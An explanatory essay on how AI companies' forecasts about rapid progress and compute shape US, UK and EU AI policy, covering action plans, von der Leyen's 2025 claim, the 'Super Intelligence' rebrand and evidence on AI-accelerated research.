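# How industry assumptions about AI's future become part of government strategy

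## Government AI strategies and the forecasts they rest on

A government AI strategy is a plan for how a state will develop, buy, use and regulate artificial intelligence. It usually contains goals, money to pursue them, rules for companies and agencies, and institutions to carry them out. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and argues for studying the whole portfolio of statutes, budgets, agencies and non-binding guidance, not just the single published document that people often call the strategy. The United States, for instance, has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Its federal strategy consists largely of executive orders, procurement, export controls and a 2025 plan with more than ninety actions. The European Union built its approach around a binding law, the AI Act.

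The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". It calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, chip factories and power supply, and a foreign policy that spreads American AI among allies while keeping advanced chips from rivals. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at a minister's request, recommends expanding the country's public AI computing for research at least twentyfold by 2030. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) proposes "AI gigafactories", publicly backed data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

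### Why a strategy needs a forecast

Very little of this will produce quick results. The Commission proposed the gigafactories in April 2025, and the tender opened in July 2026. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's public supercomputers, planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected them to start operating within 18 months, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Most of the public money will come from the EU budget that begins in 2028. In November 2026 EuroHPC JU extended the bidding, and the later of the two deadlines is now in February 2027. So a gigafactory proposed in spring 2025 will probably run its first jobs in the second half of 2028, and the public will be buying time on it into the 2030s.

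The value of that spending depends on whether developers in the 2030s still need a hundred thousand chips in one facility, and whether Europe has enough developers who want to rent the space. Faced with this uncertainty, the Commission predicted that the next generation of models would bring a leap in ability "towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and that leading this wave would take far more computing power and data.

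Export rules also depend on forecasts. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival costs chipmakers revenue now. The benefit comes later, and only if a lack of chips holds the rival back and the delay falls in years that matter. Safety laws also take effect over several years. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its prohibitions applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and in 2026 the EU rescheduled several of the duties on high-risk systems. Legislators had to guess what AI would look like when each duty took effect.

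A *trajectory assumption* is a claim that a policy relies on about how fast AI will improve, what will drive that improvement or what it will lead to. Clifford was unusually open about his. He wrote that nobody can say with certainty what AI will look like in a decade, that in his judgement experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue, and that underinvesting seemed much riskier than overinvesting. He called this an "asymmetric bet".

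Let *p* be the probability that rapid progress continues, *L* the loss from having underinvested if it does, and *W* the waste from having overinvested if it does not. Investing is the better choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W*/(*L* + *W*). If the loss would be nine times the waste, any probability of rapid progress above 10% is enough. The bet is attractive because it can be worth making even when rapid progress is unlikely.

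But *L* and *W* are also forecasts. *L* is large only if a twentyfold increase in public computing gives a medium-sized country a real stake in advanced AI, and Clifford expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest part of what Britain uses. *W* is small only if the hardware keeps its value when progress slows. Clifford gave no figure for either when he made the argument. The government still accepted the target, and its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* hedged less than Clifford had, calling expansion critical "as compute needs grow". A year later, it reported a commitment of £2 billion in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*.

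### Training, running and measuring a model

Judging these forecasts requires understanding the difference between training an AI model and running it. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. *Training* sets those numbers. Developers usually train a language model by having it predict each next fragment of a huge quantity of text, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeating. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems or do a particular job. Training for a particular job is often called fine-tuning. Running the finished model is called *inference*. A developer pays for training before the model earns anything, whereas the cost of inference grows with use.

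Both consume *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI models. The basic unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training runs involve so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. ABCI 3.0, a Japanese supercomputer that Prabhakar and colleagues include in their comparison, has 6,128 AI chips and a stated peak of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Thirty days at that speed would come to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A European gigafactory with 100,000 of the same chips would manage about 2.6 × 10²⁶ in the same month. (Real training runs achieve only part of a machine's peak, so both figures are ceilings.)

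Officials favor FLOP as a measure because a developer can estimate the total before the model exists, and some rules apply only above a set number. The count doesn't show how efficiently the developer used those operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips could do that in about twelve days. The Commission acknowledged in its plan that better techniques had made models more efficient, but said the most advanced ones would still need vast computing capacity.

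A *benchmark* tests a trained model on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers or software with planted flaws to find. Benchmarks let people compare models, but a model may score well because similar questions appeared in its training data, and a model with a high score may still do poorly on the messier job that the test represents. Scores also describe only models that already exist. To turn them into a forecast, somebody has to choose which tests matter, draw a line through past results and decide how far to extend it.

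Three terms describe what AI might become. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

Firms depart from these common meanings. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 to grade systems by level instead of setting a single threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has preferred to write about "powerful AI", which he describes mostly by its abilities, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. The meaning of superintelligence is also unsettled, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes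 confusion among federal agencies*. One company founder she interviewed uses the word for intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written of superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than humans in every field. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

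Differences in how AGI is defined matter for policy because the date in a forecast depends on the definition behind it. A model that does legal and scientific work very well but cannot repair a boiler might qualify as AGI if the test is cognitive work, but not if the test is most paid work. Two firms could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether AGI had arrived.

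### Two assumptions about the future

Current strategies rely heavily on two assumptions about AI's trajectory. One is that transformative AI is near enough to arrive within the years that today's budgets and laws are meant to cover. The other is *compute primacy*, the view that computing power is the main cause and best measure of AI capability, and so of national standing in AI.

A government can expect transformative AI soon without expecting the countries with the most compute to lead, or the reverse. Transformative AI might be decades away, and the country with the most chips might still lead in the meantime. Or it might come soon through a method that needs less compute, which would leave the owners of the largest data centres with little advantage. The European Commission's case for AI gigafactories relies on both forecasts, that a leap towards AGI is coming and that taking part requires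 much more compute.

The White House is vaguer about timing. It promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", which describes transformative AI without using the term. Its "largest ecosystem" premise covers more than chips. But it also wrote that the bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of models but their slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, and it included healthcare among the slow adopters. If that is correct, the timing of any transformation depends on organisations such as hospitals as well as on AI companies, and a forecast of model capability is not enough to predict it.

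### The firms and their roles

*Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. According to Prabhakar and colleagues' account of independent assessments, these Chinese companies' best systems were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models in mid-2026. Nvidia designs many of the chips that all these developers want, and is relevant here mainly as a seller of compute.

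These companies deal with the state in several capacities, sometimes on the same day. On 29 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia met President Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to voluntary standards that include work with independent auditors, and their executives stood behind Trump while he defended rapid data centre construction. Google and Meta were also among the listed sponsors of an event that day to launch a government AI tool. Greg Brockman of OpenAI attended the meeting. He and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation is evidence about access and perhaps about motive, but not about whether OpenAI's expectations about AI are correct.

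The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and imposes further duties for models that pose systemic risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

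The firms also supply the government. According to a White House fact sheet on AI in national security, the Department of War reached agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on its classified networks. The accompanying directive orders rapid adoption of the most advanced models from multiple vendors.

The US government invites companies to advise it on AI policy. The June order directs agencies to design the access framework "with AI developers", who will also help choose the trusted partners that get early access. The 2025 plan likewise called for asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI.

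Finally, companies are a *source of information* for the government. Under the June order, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". But the order doesn't require companies to tell the government about their latest models, as Axios noted in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Officials would learn about a model still in development when its developer chose to tell them.

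Firms' roles give them conflicting incentives. A company selling to the military or seeking permits for data centres gains when officials believe that AI will advance quickly and that compute decides the outcome. The same company may prefer to make more modest claims about AI when legislators are considering licences for dangerous models. It is therefore hard to infer from a firm's interests which way its claims are wrong, and harder still to infer that they are wrong at all.

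### Why officials lean on firms

Officials have practical reasons to listen to AI firms. The firms have their best models for weeks or months before anyone else can use them. They also have the results of experiments they never publish, including the failed ones, which would help a forecaster most. Companies also own the largest computers, and Prabhakar and colleagues found that public sources rarely give a complete inventory of private clusters or show how fully the owners use them. Public machines are smaller. When the Commission made its case for gigafactories, the EU's best AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced processors, a quarter of what it thought the next facilities should have.

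Governments are also short of people who could check the claims they hear. GovAI, a research organisation that advises governments and companies on AI policy, describes expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, as "uncomfortably scarce". In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that decision-makers often lack essential information even about what AI can do now. His examples are how much AI is raising productivity, how American and Chinese companies compare, and whether AI makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier. If these questions about the present are unresolved, officials have little independent basis for judging claims about 2030.

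Outside experts can also get forecasts wrong. GovAI's researchers asked specialists and forecasters about AI and biological risk, and found that language models had already crossed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected until after 2030. An official who had trusted that panel over a bullish AI company would have planned on the wrong timeline for these capabilities. This is one case in one field, but it is a reason not to assume a forecast is inflated just because a company made it.

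A company's approval is also weak confirmation that a government's forecast is right. When the British government adopted Clifford's plan, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised it because it "recognises where AI development is headed", as The Digital Insider reported in *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*. OpenAI stood to gain from a country that builds data centres and buys AI. It also had models and research results that British officials could not see, so it may well have known more than they did about where AI was going. It is unclear how a government that adopts a firm's view of the future could tell whether that view is right.

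## What it means for an assumption to be embedded in policy

An *embedded assumption* is one that a rule, budget, definition or institution depends on, so it keeps having effects without anyone arguing for it again. The more a government has built on a mistaken forecast, the more damage the forecast can do. A minister who repeats a bad prediction can drop it the next day, but a law that relies on it stays in force until someone changes the law.

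Assumptions become embedded by degrees, and a different question helps to detect each one.

| Degree | What has happened | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | An official states the claim in public | Where did the claim come from? |
| Relied on | Officials decide something because of the claim | What would they have decided without it? |
| Built in | A rule, budget or definition works as intended only if the claim is true | What would they have to amend or repeal to be rid of it? |
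| Stranded | The rule continues after the evidence for the claim has gone | What finding would now reverse the rule, and whose job is it to act? |

The question of where an assumption came from is the easiest to misuse. Tracing a claim to a chief executive shows who made it and perhaps why, but not whether it is true. Tracing is mainly useful for counting independent sources. If five officials all got the claim from the same interview, a government that never traces it may count one piece of evidence as five.

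It is harder to establish what officials would have decided without the claim, because most decisions have several reasons and politicians often cite a forecast to support something they already wanted. Comparing dates helps, because if a ministry drafted its plan before the forecast appeared, the forecast did not cause the plan.

An assumption can be built into a rule without any official ever stating it. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes sense only if training compute is a fair guide to danger. A regulator can apply that threshold for years without having an opinion on whether it is. Governments cannot plan without assumptions, so relying on them is not a fault in itself. Britain's state pension age, for example, depends on forecasts of how long people will live. The Pensions Act 2014 requires ministers to review that age at least every six years,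 so they have a duty to notice if life expectancy stops rising as forecast.

Some assumptions are hard to change even when somebody checks them. Clifford's asymmetric bet on British computing is an example. If the bet is worth making at any probability of rapid progress above 10%, evidence that halved the government's estimate from 60% to 30% would not change the decision. The reasoning may be correct, but it means new forecasts will almost never count against the spending, so ministers would need to decide in advance what would.

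### A sentence about human reasoning

The best-documented case began on 20 May 2025 at the EU's annual budget conference, where Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she wanted the next long-term budget to be more flexible. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that the EU had committed 90% of the current budget from the start and had flexible funds worth less than 4%. When the EU negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

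She gave no source for either date. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, requested the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It pointed to professional knowledge and scientific literature, and cited four people. Three were the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

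On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists to von der Leyen, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within a week it had more than 200 signatories. They asked her to retract her statement on AI, examine companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces a passage in which the signatories list Amodei, Huang and Altman as her sources, omitting Bengio, and call their predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

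Bengio does not run a company that sells AI models or chips, so his inclusion makes the Commission's evidence somewhat better than the letter suggests. But the views of four prominent people are still a weak basis for a date, especially when three of them lead companies that profit when governments expect rapid progress.

The signatories overreached too. They faulted the executives for lacking "formal proof", which no forecast of a technology can have, and in November 2025 they were already calling a prediction about 2026 inaccurate. The prediction was that AI would "approach" human reasoning in 2026. That was always a loose standard, and AI has improved quickly, so the prediction is easier to defend as 2026 ends than it was when they wrote.

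The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. It accused the Commission of using generative AI in public documents, including its reply to the ICCL's request, without disclosing it. The evidence included a link that pointed to ChatGPT. The link raises doubt about the sources, though it doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the reply. An official may have collected the four names after the request arrived, to support a sentence written months earlier on other grounds. In that case, even the disclosure doesn't show where the claim came from.

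The Commission defended the statement by weakening it. Its spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This did not quite contradict von der Leyen, who had said "approach", but it dropped the date, which was the part that had needed a source.

### What depended on the sentence

Von der Leyen argued that expectations about AI had changed drastically within one budget cycle, so nobody could say what the EU would need by the end of the next one, and the EU should therefore commit less money in advance. Her argument would have worked without the date, because it requires only that the forecast changed, not that the new forecast is right. If AI had made no progress in 2026, the Commission would have been wrong about AI twice, and the case for a flexible budget would have been slightly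 stronger.

She also had many other reasons, including the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and natural disasters. When the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion that July, Euronews (2025) attributed its design to her experience of back-to-back crises. On the day the scientists published their letter, LaPresse (2025) quoted a letter of hers defending the proposal by citing growing demands on the EU, strained national budgets and the coming repayment of joint loans. The Commission would very probably have proposed much the same budget if she had never mentioned AI. By the tests above, she repeated the claim, but no visible decision relied on it.

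Kris Shrishak of the ICCL, who signed the letter, and Abeba Birhane, who researches AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that the Commission had embedded the same speculation in its AI Continent plan, which forecasts a leap towards AGI. They are right that the forecast is part of the plan's case for gigafactories. But the Commission published the plan in April 2025, a month before the speech, so it can't have relied on what von der Leyen said. More likely, she and the plan's drafters shared a view that was already common in the Commission.

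The other examples are weaker. One is GPT@EC, an in-house generative AI project that the Commission expects to cost about €7 million over three years. Another is an "AI first" policy that encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions. Both depend on the assumption that AI is useful now. That assumption could be wrong, but someone could hold it while believing that AGI is a century away.

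### When a claim comes back as evidence

Other people could still rely on the sentence. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wanted the Commission to plan for sudden job losses caused by AI, and wrote recommendations for its 2025 Strategic Foresight Report. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* quotes von der Leyen's words as a sign that AI's acceleration had "caught even senior policymakers off guard". A claim that the Commission attributed largely to company executives had gone from its president's speech into an outside analysis, and from there back to the Commission.

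The circle is loose. The think tank used the quotation mainly to show that policymakers were surprised, and it had better evidence about the pace of progress, including a survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers. It called a labour shock plausible but said it was not predicting one. Its recommendation does not depend on the quotation. It also wrote before the scientists' letter appeared, so it had little chance of knowing whom von der Leyen had relied on.

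Double counting is a bigger problem. The same analysis draws on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. It also cites an Anthropic engineer on how much code Claude now writes, Nvidia's claim of a 45,000-fold gain in energy efficiency over eight years, and new agents from OpenAI. Each of the four people the Commission named is therefore connected to other evidence in the document. An official could easily take the speech, the safety report and the company statements as separate confirmations of rapid progress, even though they partly share an origin.

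The think tank asked the Commission to model a scenario in which half of knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years. A stress test like this is a fairly safe way to bring an uncertain claim into government, because officials can work out what would happen if the claim were true without deciding whether it is. It would become a problem if a ministry later cited the scenario as the Commission's forecast and based a budget on it.

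### Is a name an assumption?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that existing regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, and that the new term covers exactly what federal law already defines as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, so the new term also applies to spam filters.

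The new name seems to have come from Trump. He had proposed it at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He then polled his followers on Truth Social, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes preferred it to "superior intelligence". (Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) places the poll on X and lists different alternatives.) Technology executives signed a separate accord on the same day as the order (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). "Super intelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* before the signing.

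Politico offered a motive by describing the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The reason for choosing a name can be true or false, even though the name itself cannot. In the passages that Giella quotes, Trump justified the change by saying that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people coined the old term, and that as they keep improving they represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". This is a trajectory assumption, although a vague one. Officials now repeat it every time they use the name, but so far no rule depends on it. If it were false, the same systems would fall under the same laws and no agency would have to act differently, and another executive order could remove it.

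The order's other main provision could change this. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. Press coverage up to 6 December shows no sign of a draft, though Kratsios could have submitted one to the president without publishing it.

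The wording of that draft will matter more than the name. If Kratsios keeps the present definition under a new label, Congress would change little beyond vocabulary. If he defines Super Intelligence as AI that surpasses people, the scope of any law that uses the term will depend on a claim about what AI can do, and someone will have to decide which systems qualify. Wiley Rein's lawyers expect any change to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the authorisations for federal AI standards and research. Too ambitious a definition could exclude ordinary AI research from programmes that Congress created to fund it.

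Agencies have complied unevenly with the order. Giella found that officials were mostly following it in December, though both terms were in use. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then writes "AI" four times on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the twelve Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Earlier, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon used the old term to announce a project the day after the order, and the National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms.

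Some of the changes go beyond website wording. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities, so bidders now have a reason to use that label for their products. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported the creation of a body with "Super Intelligence" in its name, though it has no statutory authority.

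A label can attract money and organisation even when it is poorly defined. In *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip traced how scattered work on filtering and separation came together under one term and became a recognised field of research. "Super Intelligence" may not have a similar effect, since AI already had funding and a name before September.

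A more immediate problem is that the government may need the word "superintelligence" for its narrower meaning. Some politicians want rules specifically for superintelligence as researchers use the term, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in the week before Giella's article. Under the executive order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would keep the term for frontier models at or near the level researchers have in mind. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Companies that deal with both governments will have to use each government's terms, and Wiley Rein's lawyers warn of similar mismatches with international standards.

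### Why embedded assumptions last

Embedded assumptions persist partly for administrative reasons. Once a budget line is based on an assumption, jobs and contracts depend on that line, and nobody has to defend the assumption again. Removing the line requires an official willing to say that an earlier decision was mistaken, usually without any reward.

Expectations also change what people do. Van Lente described one way this happens in his 1993 dissertation, *Promising Technology*, an early work in the sociology of expectations. Researchers or firms promise what a technology will achieve to win money and attention. Sponsors who accept the promise write it into programmes and targets, which makes it a requirement. The people who made the promise then have to deliver, and their competitors have to join in or explain why they are staying out. After that, participants can keep working towards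 the target without believing the original prediction, as long as they expect everyone else to do the same.

Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling roughly every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, though he had only a handful of data points and no physical law to support the prediction. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

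Chipmakers then organised themselves around Moore's prediction, which he came to call a self-fulfilling prophecy. From the early 1990s the American industry published a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It set out how small chip features should be in each future year and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Equipment makers used it to decide what to develop and by when. A chip company that planned for slower progress risked launching products a generation behind its rivals'. The US government also paid about half the early costs of Sematech, a research consortium of chip companies.

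The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a run on a sound bank, which fails because its depositors expect it to fail. Moore's law is a looser case, since the prediction was not false to begin with and coordination could only help engineers do what physics allowed. For decades smaller transistors also ran faster, and the industry expected this to continue. But despite demand, money and that shared expectation, the chips became too hot, and in 2004 Intel cancelled a four-gigahertz Pentium 4 processor that it had already announced.

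Acting on a forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If the EU prepared so well for an AI labour shock that few workers suffered, critics could call the forecast alarmist, and the governments that had acted on it would struggle to prove otherwise.

This makes it harder to say what evidence should reverse an AI policy, because the policy may have produced some of the evidence. If governments and investors expect rapid progress and pay for more chips, researchers and experiments, AI will probably improve faster than it otherwise would. The improvement will seem to confirm the forecast, and to some extent it will. But to tell whether the forecasters understood the technology or only persuaded enough people to fund it, an official would need to compare the progress with what the spending should have produced. As with processor speeds, money cannot guarantee that the next step is possible.

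## The assumption that transformative AI is near

The argument for governments to act now on transformative AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability is rising quickly and steadily.
2. AI will soon do much of the work of AI research, which will make progress faster still.
3. Capability turns quickly into economic and military power.
4. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting lead.
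5. So governments should race, or at least prepare, now.

Officials rarely set out the whole argument in one place. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest in its 2024 annual report. Its top recommendation asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is closer to what researchers call superintelligence. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that many Americans think a race is already under way.

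### How fast AI is improving

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. At that rate, starting from the first reasoning model's score, the top score would have reached about 167 in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

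Epoch AI also tested whether progress has sped up by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. On three of the four measures, it found strong evidence that progress had become faster than a single straight line from 2023 would imply. Two separate straight lines fit those three best, which looks more like one speed-up, when developers adopted reasoning, than continuous acceleration. Forecasters therefore have to guess whether another method will have a similar effect, and the past trend offers little help with that.

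A jump in scores can also have a mundane explanation. When an Anthropic model called Mythos scored above the trend in coding in spring 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have made an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. The later scores make a fluke less likely, but they don't rule out the compute explanation, in which a developer gets some of next year's progress early and cannot repeat the increase.

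The index has no natural unit either. Epoch set the scale by giving one 2024 model a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a straight line on this index could be a curve on a scale of usefulness or profit. Epoch also revises its scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but by November Epoch's figure was 169, a difference equal to about two and a half months of normal progress.

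Mathematics provides better evidence because outsiders can check it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with known answers. Early in 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier, and by summer Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Models have also moved on to unsolved problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart, according to OpenAI's *Milestone* page.

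On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger batch of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well any fast algorithm can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Software has checked some of the proofs line by line, and officials can rely on those without trusting the company that produced them. This is true of very few other claims about AI's abilities.

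But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, since a proof is either right or wrong and there is plenty of clean text to learn from. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", where models do very well on coding and formal mathematics but often struggle with ambiguous problems or knowledge that people gain from experience.

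As of December 2026, AI capability is clearly rising quickly, but it is much less certain how much of that rise carries over to ordinary work.

### AI doing AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports the company's own measurements of how far this has gone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

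These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. As The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed over the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to hand over. Researchers also still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled, they credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

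Speeding up a whole research programme takes a lot of automation. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the programme runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, which by this formula would make the work about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed requires AI to do half of the work, and a tenfold increase requires 90%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, similarly argues that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that compute is another limit.

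The formula is crude because it ignores the help that AI gives with tasks it does not lead, and progress also depends on how much compute a company has. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, therefore tried to measure overall progress at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

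The evidence behind that estimate is mostly secret. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers. METR took no payment and had the right to disclose the redactions, so its judgement deserves much more trust than a press release. But a government that relies on it has to trust METR's reading of evidence the government can't examine.

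Anthropic seems to have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A company that has promised to take precautions at a certain level of capability has a reason to report that it is just below that level.

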